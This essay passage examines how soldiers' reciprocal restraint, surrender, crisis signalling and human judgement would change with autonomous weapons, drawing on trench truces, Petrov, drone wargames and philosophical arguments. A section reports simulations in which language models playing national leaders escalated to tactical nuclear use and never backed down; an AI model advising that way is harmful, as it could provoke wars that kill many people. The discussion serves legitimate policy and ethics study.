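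Each side had to show that it was holding back by choice, so German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, and artillery crews landed a few accurate shells. Soldiers also made their firing predictable. One British gun shelled the same place at seven every evening, so punctually that some Germans crept out to watch the shell burst. The Germans knew when to keep clear, and headquarters could still count the rounds as fighting.

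Soldiers punished breaches, often with two or three shots for one. A British soldier wrote that his unit seldom used rifle grenades because the Germans sent back three for each. If both sides had followed that rule, one grenade would have led to three, then nine, then 27. Axelrod thinks this seldom happened because the side that started the exchange accepted the heavier reply, and because many shots missed.

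An apology could also help. German shells once interrupted a quiet spell in which men from both sides were standing on their parapets. A Saxon soldier climbed back up, shouted that his side was sorry, and blamed the Prussian artillery. He risked being shot to tell the enemy that his unit had not wanted the shelling.

The artillery constantly endangered the truces because gunners sat further back and had less to fear from retaliation. Infantrymen therefore tried to stay on good terms with the artillery's forward observers. Battalions also changed places about every eight days, and departing soldiers explained the local understandings to their replacements.

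Allied generals wanted constant aggression because they expected Germany to run out of men first if both sides suffered equal losses. But they could not easily tell which soldiers were shooting to kill. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no-man's-land.

Raids ended these truces. Headquarters ordered parties of ten to 200 men to enter the enemy's trenches and kill or capture the soldiers there. Nobody could fake a raid, because the party had to come back with either prisoners or casualties. After a raid, neither side knew when or where the next attack would come. Headquarters also ordered the retaliatory raids and set their size, so the men at the front could no longer let the fighting die down. According to Axelrod, the British command began raiding mainly to show the French that it was doing its share, and didn't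 realise that the raids would destroy the truces.

### Whether the prisoner's dilemma explains the truces

Axelrod treats each pair of opposing battalions as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each side was tempted to shoot to kill, which would weaken the enemy before the next big battle. He compares their conduct to tit for tat, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move.

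The philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, reply that Axelrod's account leaves out most of what needs explaining. Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and the game does not explain why some sectors were quiet and others were not. Ashworth's own explanation is that truces arose overwhelmingly between non-elite units, whose attitudes and incentives differed from those of elite troops. Truces also broke down for reasons other than raids, including tunnelling under enemy trenches and tensions within each army. Retaliating three times for each attack is not tit for tat, and the game does not account for the rituals and moral feelings that Axelrod himself describes.

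Northcott and Alexandrova also deny that soldiers' talk of reciprocity supports the model, because it shows that the soldiers understood the logic without the model. One soldier wrote a story in which British troops, ordered to carry out a raid, offer the Germans money and a stray dog in exchange for a volunteer prisoner. The Germans refuse but offer a fresh corpse if the British will bury it decently. The British send the body to headquarters and report a raid that never took place.

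In *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about*, Seiyama (2018) makes the narrower objection that if both sides really played tit for tat, there would be no attacks, and a single attack would set off endless retaliation. With the scores used earlier for the repeated game, one mistaken shot would leave the two sides taking turns to attack, and each would average 2.5 a round instead of 3. In the trenches, attacks did happen, and the retaliation usually stopped. Seiyama keeps the repeated game but prefers strategies in which a side forgives some breaches or accepts punishment for its own mistakes. He adds that the soldiers' moves also served as messages. The Saxon's apology fits this account better than it fits tit for tat.

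These objections make a persuasive case that the game does not predict where truces will form. The same payoffs can support either restraint or unlimited war, so something else must determine which occurs, and in the trenches much of that was up to the men. But the critics do not deny that reciprocity kept the truces going, and Northcott and Alexandrova think its role was too obvious to need a model.

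In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*, the political scientist Yvonne Chiu writes that sustained truces of this kind did not develop outside trench warfare. In most wars, automation may therefore remove little local bargaining of this sort, although she sees a weaker version of the same restraint when a soldier declines to shoot a man on a cigarette break.

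### Surrender depends on an expected response

Surrender is a much more common bargain between enemies. The first Additional Protocol of 1977 bans attacks on people who are out of the fight, including anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The ban applies whenever the attacker should have recognised the surrender, even if he did not. The protocol also forbids commanders to deny quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, or to threaten to do so.

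The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, points out that surrender saves lives on the winning side too, because the losers would otherwise keep shooting. Suppose a trapped soldier thinks he has a 30% chance of surviving if he fights on. Surrender is the safer choice only if he thinks the enemy is more than 30% likely to spare him. An army that ignores white flags, as some American troops did in the Pacific, therefore gives enemy soldiers a reason to fight on and kill more of its men.

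Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons could weaken this expectation. Detecting an enemy soldier may be fairly easy for a machine, but detecting that he has dropped his rifle, left cover and raised his hands may be harder. The signs of surrender also vary between armies and types of unit, so Sparrow thinks that recognising surrender ultimately means recognising an intention. The soldier must intend to stop fighting and submit to his opponents' control. He must also intend them to see this, and intend his signal to be clear enough that missing it would be unreasonable.

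Fake surrender, a form of perfidy under the law of war, makes it harder for an autonomous weapon to handle surrender. If a weapon spared everyone who raised their hands, troops could raise them whenever it appeared and resume fighting when it left. Sparrow thinks that even soldiers who surrendered honestly to a machine that could not take prisoners would be entitled to rejoin the war if nobody came to collect them within a reasonable time. Armies might then suspect every surrender to a machine.

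How reliable the machine must be depends on what armies owe to people who surrender. Sparrow considers requiring it to do as well as soldiers actually do, though they are sometimes careless, or as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check. He also considers requiring near perfection, because a surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked at all. He does not choose among these standards, but notes that people who judge weapons only by the number of lives saved should accept the lowest one.

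He considers four ways around the problem:

- **Human approval before every attack.** This would work only with a radio link and enough time, and armies want autonomous weapons partly for situations that have neither.
- **Narrower targets or weaker weapons.** A weapon that attacked only troops who were firing would teach them to stop whenever it came near. Non-lethal weapons can still kill.
- **Surrender beacons.** Soldiers could carry a device that transmits an agreed signal, but militias would probably not have them, and a soldier who lost his could not surrender.
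- **Use only where surrender is easy to recognise.** Tank crews typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle. Sparrow finds this option the most promising, though it would rule out much infantry fighting.

Sparrow thinks that if a weapon cannot recognise surrender, it matters how long the weapon operates after launch. A heavy torpedo can run for up to 40 minutes. If the target ship surrenders in that time and the torpedo still sinks it, he calls this a tragedy but not a war crime, because the ship was a lawful target when the attackers fired. He says autonomous weapons used this way are on a "tight leash". On a "long leash", a weapon might search a wide area of sea for any military vessel, and nobody would have checked whether the ship it found had surrendered. The commander who launched it would know that some crews might have no chance to surrender.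 Whether that amounts to denying quarter depends on whether armies must protect the opportunity to surrender or only avoid denying it on purpose.

### Whether machines can recognise surrender

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, rejects the argument from intention. He says the legal test is what the soldier does. A soldier who privately wants to give up but shows no sign of it remains a lawful target, while one who raises his hands is protected, even if his enemies suspect a trick, until he does something hostile such as reaching for his gun. Heller adds that fake surrender would have died out long ago if people were good at detecting it. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it could wait longer than a frightened soldier before deciding to fire.

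*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) takes the same view of the law and reports that some existing autonomous platforms can already recognise raised hands and discarded weapons. It also argues that the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear that a man is too badly wounded to fight. A pilot usually cannot, but that does not make air attacks illegal.

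These replies weaken Sparrow's claim that a machine must read minds. They do less to answer his worry about the long leash, since a machine that recognises raised hands in good conditions may not recognise them through smoke or from a bad angle. The comparison with pilots also has the awkward consequence that a wounded enemy loses protection if an army replaces the infantryman in the trench with a machine that perceives less.

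Ukraine has begun replacing some soldiers with machines. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026), in *'Robots don't bleed'*, report that one Ukrainian unit aims to replace a third of its infantry with drones and robots this year. Its commander described an operation in summer 2025 in which two Russians surrendered to ground robots and drones with no Ukrainian soldier present. Ukraine has encouraged such surrenders for years. Articles of War's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023) describes an early scheme, "I Want to Live", that invited Russian soldiers to surrender to drones. In March 2026, a drone operator used a loudspeaker to tell four Russians to raise their hands and follow the drone, and they walked to Ukrainian lines, according to UNIAN's *Підніміть руки та слідуйте за нами*.

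In these cases a person was watching through the camera and could decide to accept the surrender. *Operation Vivaldi*, in The Straits Times, reported in November that even the armed ground robots in Ukraine's latest counteroffensive were remotely controlled. The surrenders show that soldiers will trust an enemy miles away if he can see them and tell them what to do, but they are not evidence that soldiers would trust a weapon that no person is controlling.

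The law of war protects people who are already in the enemy's power. Umbrello and Wood argue that if autonomous weapons become so superior that ordinary soldiers are helpless against them, those soldiers should count as out of the fight even before they surrender. If courts accepted this, armies could lawfully kill fewer people with their most capable weapons than with weaker ones.

### Compassion, anger and refusal

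Critics of autonomous weapons often say human compassion restrains war in ways no program can. Human Rights Watch has called compassion a key safeguard against the killing of civilians, and the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus values a soldier's freedom not to pull the trigger even when shooting would be legal.

Heller thinks this describes an older kind of war. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see the people below, and he says a drone operator's targets look like little more than smudges on a screen. Compassion also cannot prevent mistakes. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% in Afghanistan alone. Above all, he argues that stress and anger do far more harm than compassion does good. Axelrod's findings on the trenches offer some support for this. Raids made soldiers feel obliged to avenge dead comrades,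 and each act of revenge provoked another.

But Heller is too quick to dismiss compassion at a distance. Chiu writes in her Institute for Advanced Study essay that American drone operators see their targets' faces and may follow them through daily life for days before killing them. Many feel uneasy about killing this way, partly because they run no risk themselves, though their unease does not show that they spare anyone.

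Soldiers can also refuse an unlawful order to kill civilians, but Heller argues that they are far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them. He infers this from a list of 20 conflicts in which armed groups or states were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. The inference is weak because an order that soldiers refused, or that a commander never gave because he expected refusal, may leave no record to compare with the killings.

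Heller also suggests that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it identified as a civilian, whatever its operator ordered. This would help against a rogue operator or a junior officer, but much less against a government that wanted a massacre and controlled the software. One design he cites, by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, would let two people with special permission override the legal rules. A commander would then need the cooperation of only two people to remove a limit that he might once have needed a whole company of soldiers to ignore.

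Mercy towards enemy soldiers is harder to defend on military grounds. At Anzio in Italy during the Second World War, some British soldiers saw a German strolling in the open, enjoying the spring weather. They could lawfully have shot him, but they frightened him away. Their sergeant was annoyed because the man would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller sides with the sergeant. He says that the spared man might later have killed prisoners or Jews, and that an army that often showed such mercy would lose, which would be a disaster if it were defending its country.

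### What changes when soldiers no longer choose

An autonomous weapon could have made the bargain at the ration road only if engineers had programmed it to spare enemy supply wagons for as long as the enemy spared its own side's. A commander would have to approve that rule, but the trench truces survived because commanders could not see them. Soldiers would also find it hard to miss on purpose with a weapon that recorded every target and shot. The same is true of remotely operated drones if superiors watch the video, so local bargaining may disappear even while people still choose the targets.

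Some forms of mercy could survive because they serve the army's interests. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in March that every Russian who surrenders to a drone is a chance to bring a Ukrainian prisoner home, UNIAN reported. A government with that motive would want its machines to accept surrender, whether or not anyone felt compassion. That motive would give it no reason to spare a man like the one at Anzio, who was not surrendering.

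Automation would also remove a soldier's panic and vengeance from the decision to fire, but the people who set a weapon's targets can still want revenge. In the trenches, retaliation that headquarters ordered was harder to stop than retaliation that soldiers began themselves, because the men at the front were no longer free to let it die down. Autonomous weapons could have the same effect if commanders answered each attack by widening the list of targets and nobody nearer the fighting could hold back.

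Many commanders would welcome the loss of local truces. Chiu acknowledges that cooperation with an enemy can delay victory or make it less likely, and an army trying to drive out invaders has good reason to object when its soldiers let them eat in peace. The generals of 1915 had to order men into enemy trenches to make sure that they fought, whereas commanders with autonomous weapons could rely on the software to carry out attacks.

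## How human decisions signal intent in a crisis

Governments close to war try to work out whether a rival means to attack, is bluffing or has made a mistake. They look at what the rival did, who did it, who authorised it and what the rival put at risk. In 1983 a Soviet officer on a night shift had to make this judgement from little more than a computer's warning.

### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. Oko signalled that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, then four more. Tension was already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Protocol required Petrov to pass the warning up the chain of command. He reported a false alarm instead and waited for other evidence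 of an attack, which never came. The satellites' sensors had picked up sunlight on high clouds, and Oko's computers had classed it as missile launches.

Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the warning. As an engineer, he knew that Oko was new and unreliable, and the ground radars showed nothing. He also reasoned about intent. He expected an American government that wanted a nuclear war to begin with hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to destroy the United States in return. In terms of the earlier calculation on noise, a fault was much more likely than an attack to produce a warning of five missiles.

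Petrov's case shows that a person can reject a false warning by using knowledge that the system's designers did not build into it. It is uncertain whether he prevented a nuclear war, because he had no power to launch anything and his superiors might also have doubted the warning or waited for the radars. It is also a single case, and people remember it because it ended well. Another officer might have followed the protocol. Engineers could have written a rule to disregard a handful of missiles unless radar confirmed them, but they would have had to think of it beforehand, and an enemy who learned of the rule could have exploited it with a small attack.

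Petrov's restraint did not affect what the Americans thought of Soviet intentions. The incident became public only in the 1990s, when his former commander, Yuri Votintsev, described it in his memoirs.

### Authority and risk

In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a US aircraft without authorisation from Moscow. As Lin-Greenberg (2022) recounts in *Wargame of Drones*, this nearly led to American strikes on air defence sites on the island, and President Kennedy said that the United States should bomb the sites if they fired on more planes. The shootdown did not reflect a change in Soviet policy, but Kennedy had no reliable way of knowing that.

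When a government learns that a rival's local officer acted alone, it can decide that his act doesn't show the rival's intent and press his superiors to discipline him. If an autonomous air defence battery fired, it would be harder to tell whether anyone had authorised the shot. The cause might be an order that morning, a setting somebody chose weeks before, or a fault. The government that owned the battery might need days to find out which, and its rival would have to decide how to respond in the meantime.

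A government also reveals how much it cares about a dispute by what it puts in danger. Suppose two governments claim the same island. Making the rival back down is worth 10 to a government that badly wants the island and 3 to one that hardly does. Sending a crewed warship subtracts 5 from that value, allowing for the chance that sailors will die, and sending a drone subtracts 1. Only a government that badly wants the island will send the ship, because the other kind would lose 2 even if its rival backed down. When the ship arrives, the rival therefore learns that the government badly wants the island. The rival can't learn this from a drone, because either kind of government would send one. Game theorists call an act like sending the ship a costly signal.

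Taking people out of the decision can make a threat more believable. A leader who has threatened to retaliate may back down, but a weapon set to fire at anything that crosses a line will fire. This deters a rival only if the rival knows about the setting and believes it. It also means that nobody can hold back if the rival crosses the line by accident. If both sides set up weapons this way, a navigation error could start a battle that neither side chose.

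### What officers do when they lose a drone

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents may have differed in other ways, so Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and US Air Force reserve officer, used a wargame to test the effect of having a crew on board.

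He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams, each playing a US military planning staff. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams heard that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three heard that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

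All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Lin-Greenberg says seven games are too few for statistical inference, but this split would be surprising if the crew made no difference. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whatever they lost, random assignment had only a 1 in 35 chance of putting all three in the group that lost a crew.

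The players' discussions suggest why they chose differently. Those who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that it was not going to war over a Predator. An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." But all the teams spent more time discussing how to prevent further attacks than expressing anger. Three of the four drone teams worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation. The drone teams wanted Katunia to know that they had noticed the attack, and their proposals included diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force.

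Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose harsher responses when the aircraft had a pilot on board, even if the pilot was captured or rescued. Deaths therefore do not explain the whole difference. The officers seem to have considered an attack on a crewed aircraft more serious in itself.

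The wargame teams faced no live opponent and were advising a commander, whereas a president would also have to think about voters. Some evidence suggests that presidents can reason the same way. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, Donald Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

The same reasoning makes drones more tempting targets. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they expected little retaliation. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article on his book *The Remote Revolution*, describes a similar pattern on NATO's border. NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their airspace, but when three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace, allied aircraft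 intercepted them without trying to shoot them down.

In all these cases, people were flying the drones or had planned their flights. The results therefore concern how a government responds when it loses a machine, not how it would respond if a machine had also made the decisions.

### A wargame with machines on both sides

Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined that situation in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Their wargame was set in a future where China dominates East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance its power. All four countries have AI and autonomous weapons. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the moves in December 2020.

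After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system, but this had little effect. Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, and China only watched. China's AI system then directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The blockade failed, and the bewildered American players saw no point in it. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down uncrewed ones. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets,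 killing more people, and the fleets withdrew.

Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. Instead, she said, "it was a different game" once people had died. China may have thought it was taking little risk because it had destroyed only uncrewed ships and aircraft. But those losses added up, and its opponents responded by attacking a crewed target. Players in Lin-Greenberg's wargame faced the loss of one drone, whereas those in RAND's faced repeated attacks. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated drone losses to provoke stronger responses, especially from countries with few drones.

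RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to attack. It is most likely when machines decide and people are exposed, because nobody can slow events down and each mistake may kill someone. In RAND's wargame, Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one. The safer arrangement put Japan and the United States at a military disadvantage because it left them reacting to China's moves.

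A single game is weak evidence, and its designers and players had to imagine how future machines would behave. RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa account, however, Japan and the United States seem to have deliberately taken the step that caused the first deaths, after concluding that China's conduct was unacceptable. The game better supports the worry about misreading, because the American players could not work out what the lone destroyer was meant to achieve and so missed whatever message China intended.

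RAND also found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits the island example, although others may not see replacing crews with machines as a weaker commitment. Players changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve, but such signals are easy to miss because a ship with its defences on automatic looks much like any other. RAND also expects machines to be poor at understanding human signals, especially signs that a rival wants to calm things down.

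### Accidents involving a rival's AI

If a machine kills someone by mistake, calling the death a malfunction may not dissuade the victim's government from retaliating. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. One described a hypothetical accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more justified when the weapon used AI than when only human operators were involved.

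This result is compatible with the wargames on drones. Officers are more forgiving when they lose a machine, but less forgiving when the other side's machine kills their people. Using an uncrewed force could therefore calm an incident in which only machines are lost, but inflame one in which people are killed. The result also suggests that governments may not readily accept malfunction as an excuse. Even if no human decided to fire, the experts may have blamed the rival for the human decision to deploy a weapon it could not fully control.

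In the other experiment, experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. This suggests that some officials would be as suspicious of a machine's warning as Petrov was, and that they might also disregard a true one.

Just knowing that a rival uses AI may matter less. In *Algorithmic Stability*, the Washington think tank CSIS reports crisis simulations it ran in early 2023 as a randomised trial, varying how far a rival great power had adopted AI. The differences had no observable effect on the strategy of the players, who generally combined several instruments of power regardless. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likewise sees a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence. But the CSIS result concerns a rival's general capability, and players might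 respond quite differently once an AI weapon had killed someone.

### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders could also ask a language model how to respond to a rival. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. In 95% of the simulations, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave way or withdrew, even under acute pressure, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

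Governments try to make their threats credible so that rivals will back down. In Payne's simulations, threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and conflict accelerated when both sides' threats were credible. If a government followed advice from a system that behaved this way, a rival's show of resolve could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, got different results when they changed the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The AI players set their own aims and could make any move they liked. They avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. When one country was given more tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In a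 third version, League and Dawson told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that models escalate because of the objectives people give them. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attribute the escalation to the text that models learn from, which contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their games also differed from Payne's in both objectives and format, as his models chose moves from a menu. They propose running one model a few hundred times in one scenario, varying the objectives and the format separately.

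An older exercise also counts against the idea that models always favour force. In December 2023 the National Security Institute at George Mason University compared human players with generative AI in a simulated Taiwan crisis. Its report, *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), found that the human team was proactive and sometimes aggressive, while the AI's recommendations were more reactive and defensive. Developers have since replaced the 2023 models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it is another sign that an AI's behaviour depends on the model and the set-up.

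If League and Dawson are right about objectives, the person who writes a model's instructions makes much of the decision before the crisis starts. A rival would see the resulting move but not the instructions, so it could not tell whether a sudden escalation reflected a government's considered aim or a staff officer's careless wording.

Models might also make some governments easier to predict. League and Dawson point out that a state could better predict its adversary's decisions if it knew which model the adversary used. It could run the same model thousands of times, which is impossible with a human leader. Useful predictions would also require knowing roughly what instructions and intelligence the adversary had given the model. But a model may be predictable because its decisions depend little on events. In some Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in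 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game, so a Russian player could have predicted the invasion but not deterred it.

### Whether uncrewed forces make war less likely

The experiments give fairly good reason to think a government will find it easier to let the loss of a drone pass than the loss of a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg applies this to 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a planned summit collapsed. He thinks the summit would probably have gone ahead if the plane had been a drone, because there would have been no prisoner and both governments could have kept quiet.

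But he also finds that leaders use drones in situations where they would not have risked a crew. The total risk of war may therefore rise even if each incident is less likely to escalate. In a hypothetical example, a country sends crewed aircraft into a disputed area and has four clashes a year, each with a 5% chance of leading to war. Its yearly risk is about 19%. If drones cut the chance to 2% per clash but the number of clashes rises to 20, the yearly risk is about 33%. With ten clashes, it would be roughly the same as with crewed aircraft. A calmer response to each loss therefore does not prove that drones make war less likely.

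RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) raises a similar concern, using a game-theoretic model of great powers confronting each other over another country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of winning, lowering the economic cost or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and a survey for the same project found that robotic weapons made no significant difference to Russian public support for a military intervention.

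Evidence on machine speed and unclear authority is thinner. The Forge, an Australian military website, cites a Center for Naval Analyses report predicting that automated systems will escalate crises, but notes that the argument is largely conceptual. RAND's wargame is suggestive at most, and no experiment described here measured how well people judge a rival's intent when they have seconds instead of hours. The danger is still plausible, because the people who showed restraint in Lin-Greenberg's games had time to talk. Each team had half an hour, and several players argued their colleagues out of a harsher response. A system that automatically returned fire at once would have prevented that discussion, even if only a drone had been lost.

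The strongest argument for uncrewed forces therefore depends on people still deciding how to respond to an incident. Using a remotely controlled aircraft instead of a crewed one probably makes an incident less dangerous, but automating the work of the staff who discuss it afterwards could easily make it more dangerous.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* presents the agreement as evidence that rivals can cooperate to reduce the risk of an inadvertent war. Britain, France and the United States had made a broader promise in 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep people involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on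 nuclear use.

The word "informing" matters because Petrov's job was to inform the people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A government could automate that job and still keep the promise Biden and Xi made, as long as a leader gave the final order. That leader might then have a few minutes to judge a warning that no human had checked. The Stanley Center, an American foundation that works on nuclear policy, similarly concludes from Petrov's case that having a human notionally in the loop is not enough.

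These promises are political statements rather than treaties, so Biden's agreement with Xi did not legally bind his successor, who took office two months later. Neither promise provides for inspections, and checking how another state uses software in its nuclear command would be even harder than verifying human control of ordinary weapons. In 2026 the promises therefore remain useful mainly as declarations of what each government considers acceptable.

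A government may also have strong reasons to automate. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that autonomous systems look more attractive to a country that fears it could not retaliate after a nuclear strike. Automation might make its warning systems more reliable and give its leaders more time, but it might also narrow their options or lead them to trust a machine too readily. Many past accidents raised tensions between countries without causing escalation, but people handled those accidents, so the record offers only limited reassurance about systems that would respond by themselves.

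*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes a more modest measure for conventional forces, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement based on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. A government that had explained in advance how its drones behave near foreign ships would have a better chance of persuading a rival that a collision was an accident, though it might have to reveal some military secrets.

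## Whether respect for an enemy requires a human decision

Some philosophers would oppose using an autonomous weapon against people even if it never hit the wrong target and its owners could explain everything it did. They think respect for an enemy requires a human being to decide to kill him. Their opponents think an army should use whichever weapon will cause the least death and suffering. Earlier sections treated reciprocity as a way of enforcing restraint, but in this debate it means that a moral duty must bind both parties alike.

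### Brand's argument from exchanging places

Brand (2023), in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, defends a ban that no improvement in technology could lift. His argument has four premises:

1. The rules on how to fight a war rest on duties, not results. The basic duty comes from Immanuel Kant: treat every rational being as an end in itself, never merely as a means.
2. A moral duty must have authority over everyone, whatever role a person happens to occupy.
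3. A duty can bind two parties in this way only if they could exchange places, at least in thought, so they must be fundamentally alike.
4. A machine can never be enough like a person, above all because death does not concern it as it concerns people.

Brand concludes that people and autonomous weapons cannot both be subject to the duties of war, and that armies therefore must not use these weapons. Brand's premises do not depend on how accurate the weapons are, so the conclusion applies even to a perfectly accurate weapon.

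The second premise comes from Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian philosopher. Brand illustrates it with a civilian in a war zone who demands that a soldier spare her because she is a bystander. She is giving him a reason, not just pleading for mercy, and that reason must also apply to her. If he were the civilian and she the soldier, she would have to spare him. If a drone confronts her instead, she cannot sensibly accept the same duty toward it, because it has no life for her to spare. On Brand's account, she and the drone therefore cannot share a duty.

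The first premise is open to doubt. As Heller points out, the law of war lets a soldier kill an enemy who is asleep far behind the front, and this permission is hard to derive from a duty to treat the enemy as an end in himself. *Limiting the Killing in War* (2012) argues that the best rules for combat do not follow the morality of individual rights, because no rules could make war fully justified. If that is right, Brand may still have a moral argument for a ban, but he cannot claim, as he does, that states have already accepted one by accepting the law's principles.

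The third premise also needs care. Soldiers must spare infants, who cannot owe them anything in return, so one party can owe a duty to another that is incapable of having duties. Brand could answer that a soldier and an infant are both mortal and that the soldier was once an infant. Miller (2023), in *War, Reciprocity and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, holds that principles of reciprocity depend on the particular case and become general only through convention or law. If he is right, a ban without exceptions would need more than reciprocity to support it.

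The largest problem for Brand's argument is deciding who the parties are. It doesn't matter that a rifle cannot exchange places with anyone, because the soldier holding it can. If an autonomous weapon is also equipment, the parties are the commander who launches it and the person it kills, and those two could exchange places. Brand's argument therefore needs a further premise, that the weapon takes over the soldier's role and not just the rifle's.

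### Recognising the target as a person

Brand extended arguments by Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, who ask whether an attacker can recognise the target as a person. Asaro argues that a machine cannot appreciate the value of a human life or give reasons for what it does, and so cannot replace a soldier.

*Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) begins with a 1972 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even hostile acts must treat the enemy as a person. For Nagel, an attacker must respond to something about the individual he attacks, such as that individual's part in the fighting. Sparrow applies this to the legal duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, arguing that a soldier who checks whether a man is a civilian acknowledges that the man may have a right not to be attacked. When an autonomous weapon attacks, Sparrow writes, there is in a sense "no one who decides" whether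 the target should live or die.

Brand thinks this leaves a loophole. If the objection is that present machines cannot recognise a person's value, it would not apply to a future machine that could. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has used that possibility to defend autonomous weapons. Brand tries to close the loophole by requiring that the parties be alike.

Sparrow's case for a ban is conditional for another reason. He admits that an autonomous weapon may be only a tool with which an officer kills, so that somebody did decide. His argument then rests on what the choice of tool expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime, even though it causes the dead man no pain, because it shows contempt for him. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention, and Sparrow thinks the same is true of killing by robot. He cites a 2013 survey that found strong public hostility to allowing robots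 to kill, and says that exposing people to such a death treats them "like vermin".

Conventions can change, and Sparrow concedes that people may get used to autonomous weapons, as they did to artillery and submarines. He accepts that his argument would then fail, but he expects outrage to grow instead. The survey by Jungherr and colleagues suggests that the public has not accepted these weapons so far. But people may oppose them because they expect mistakes rather than because they think them disrespectful.

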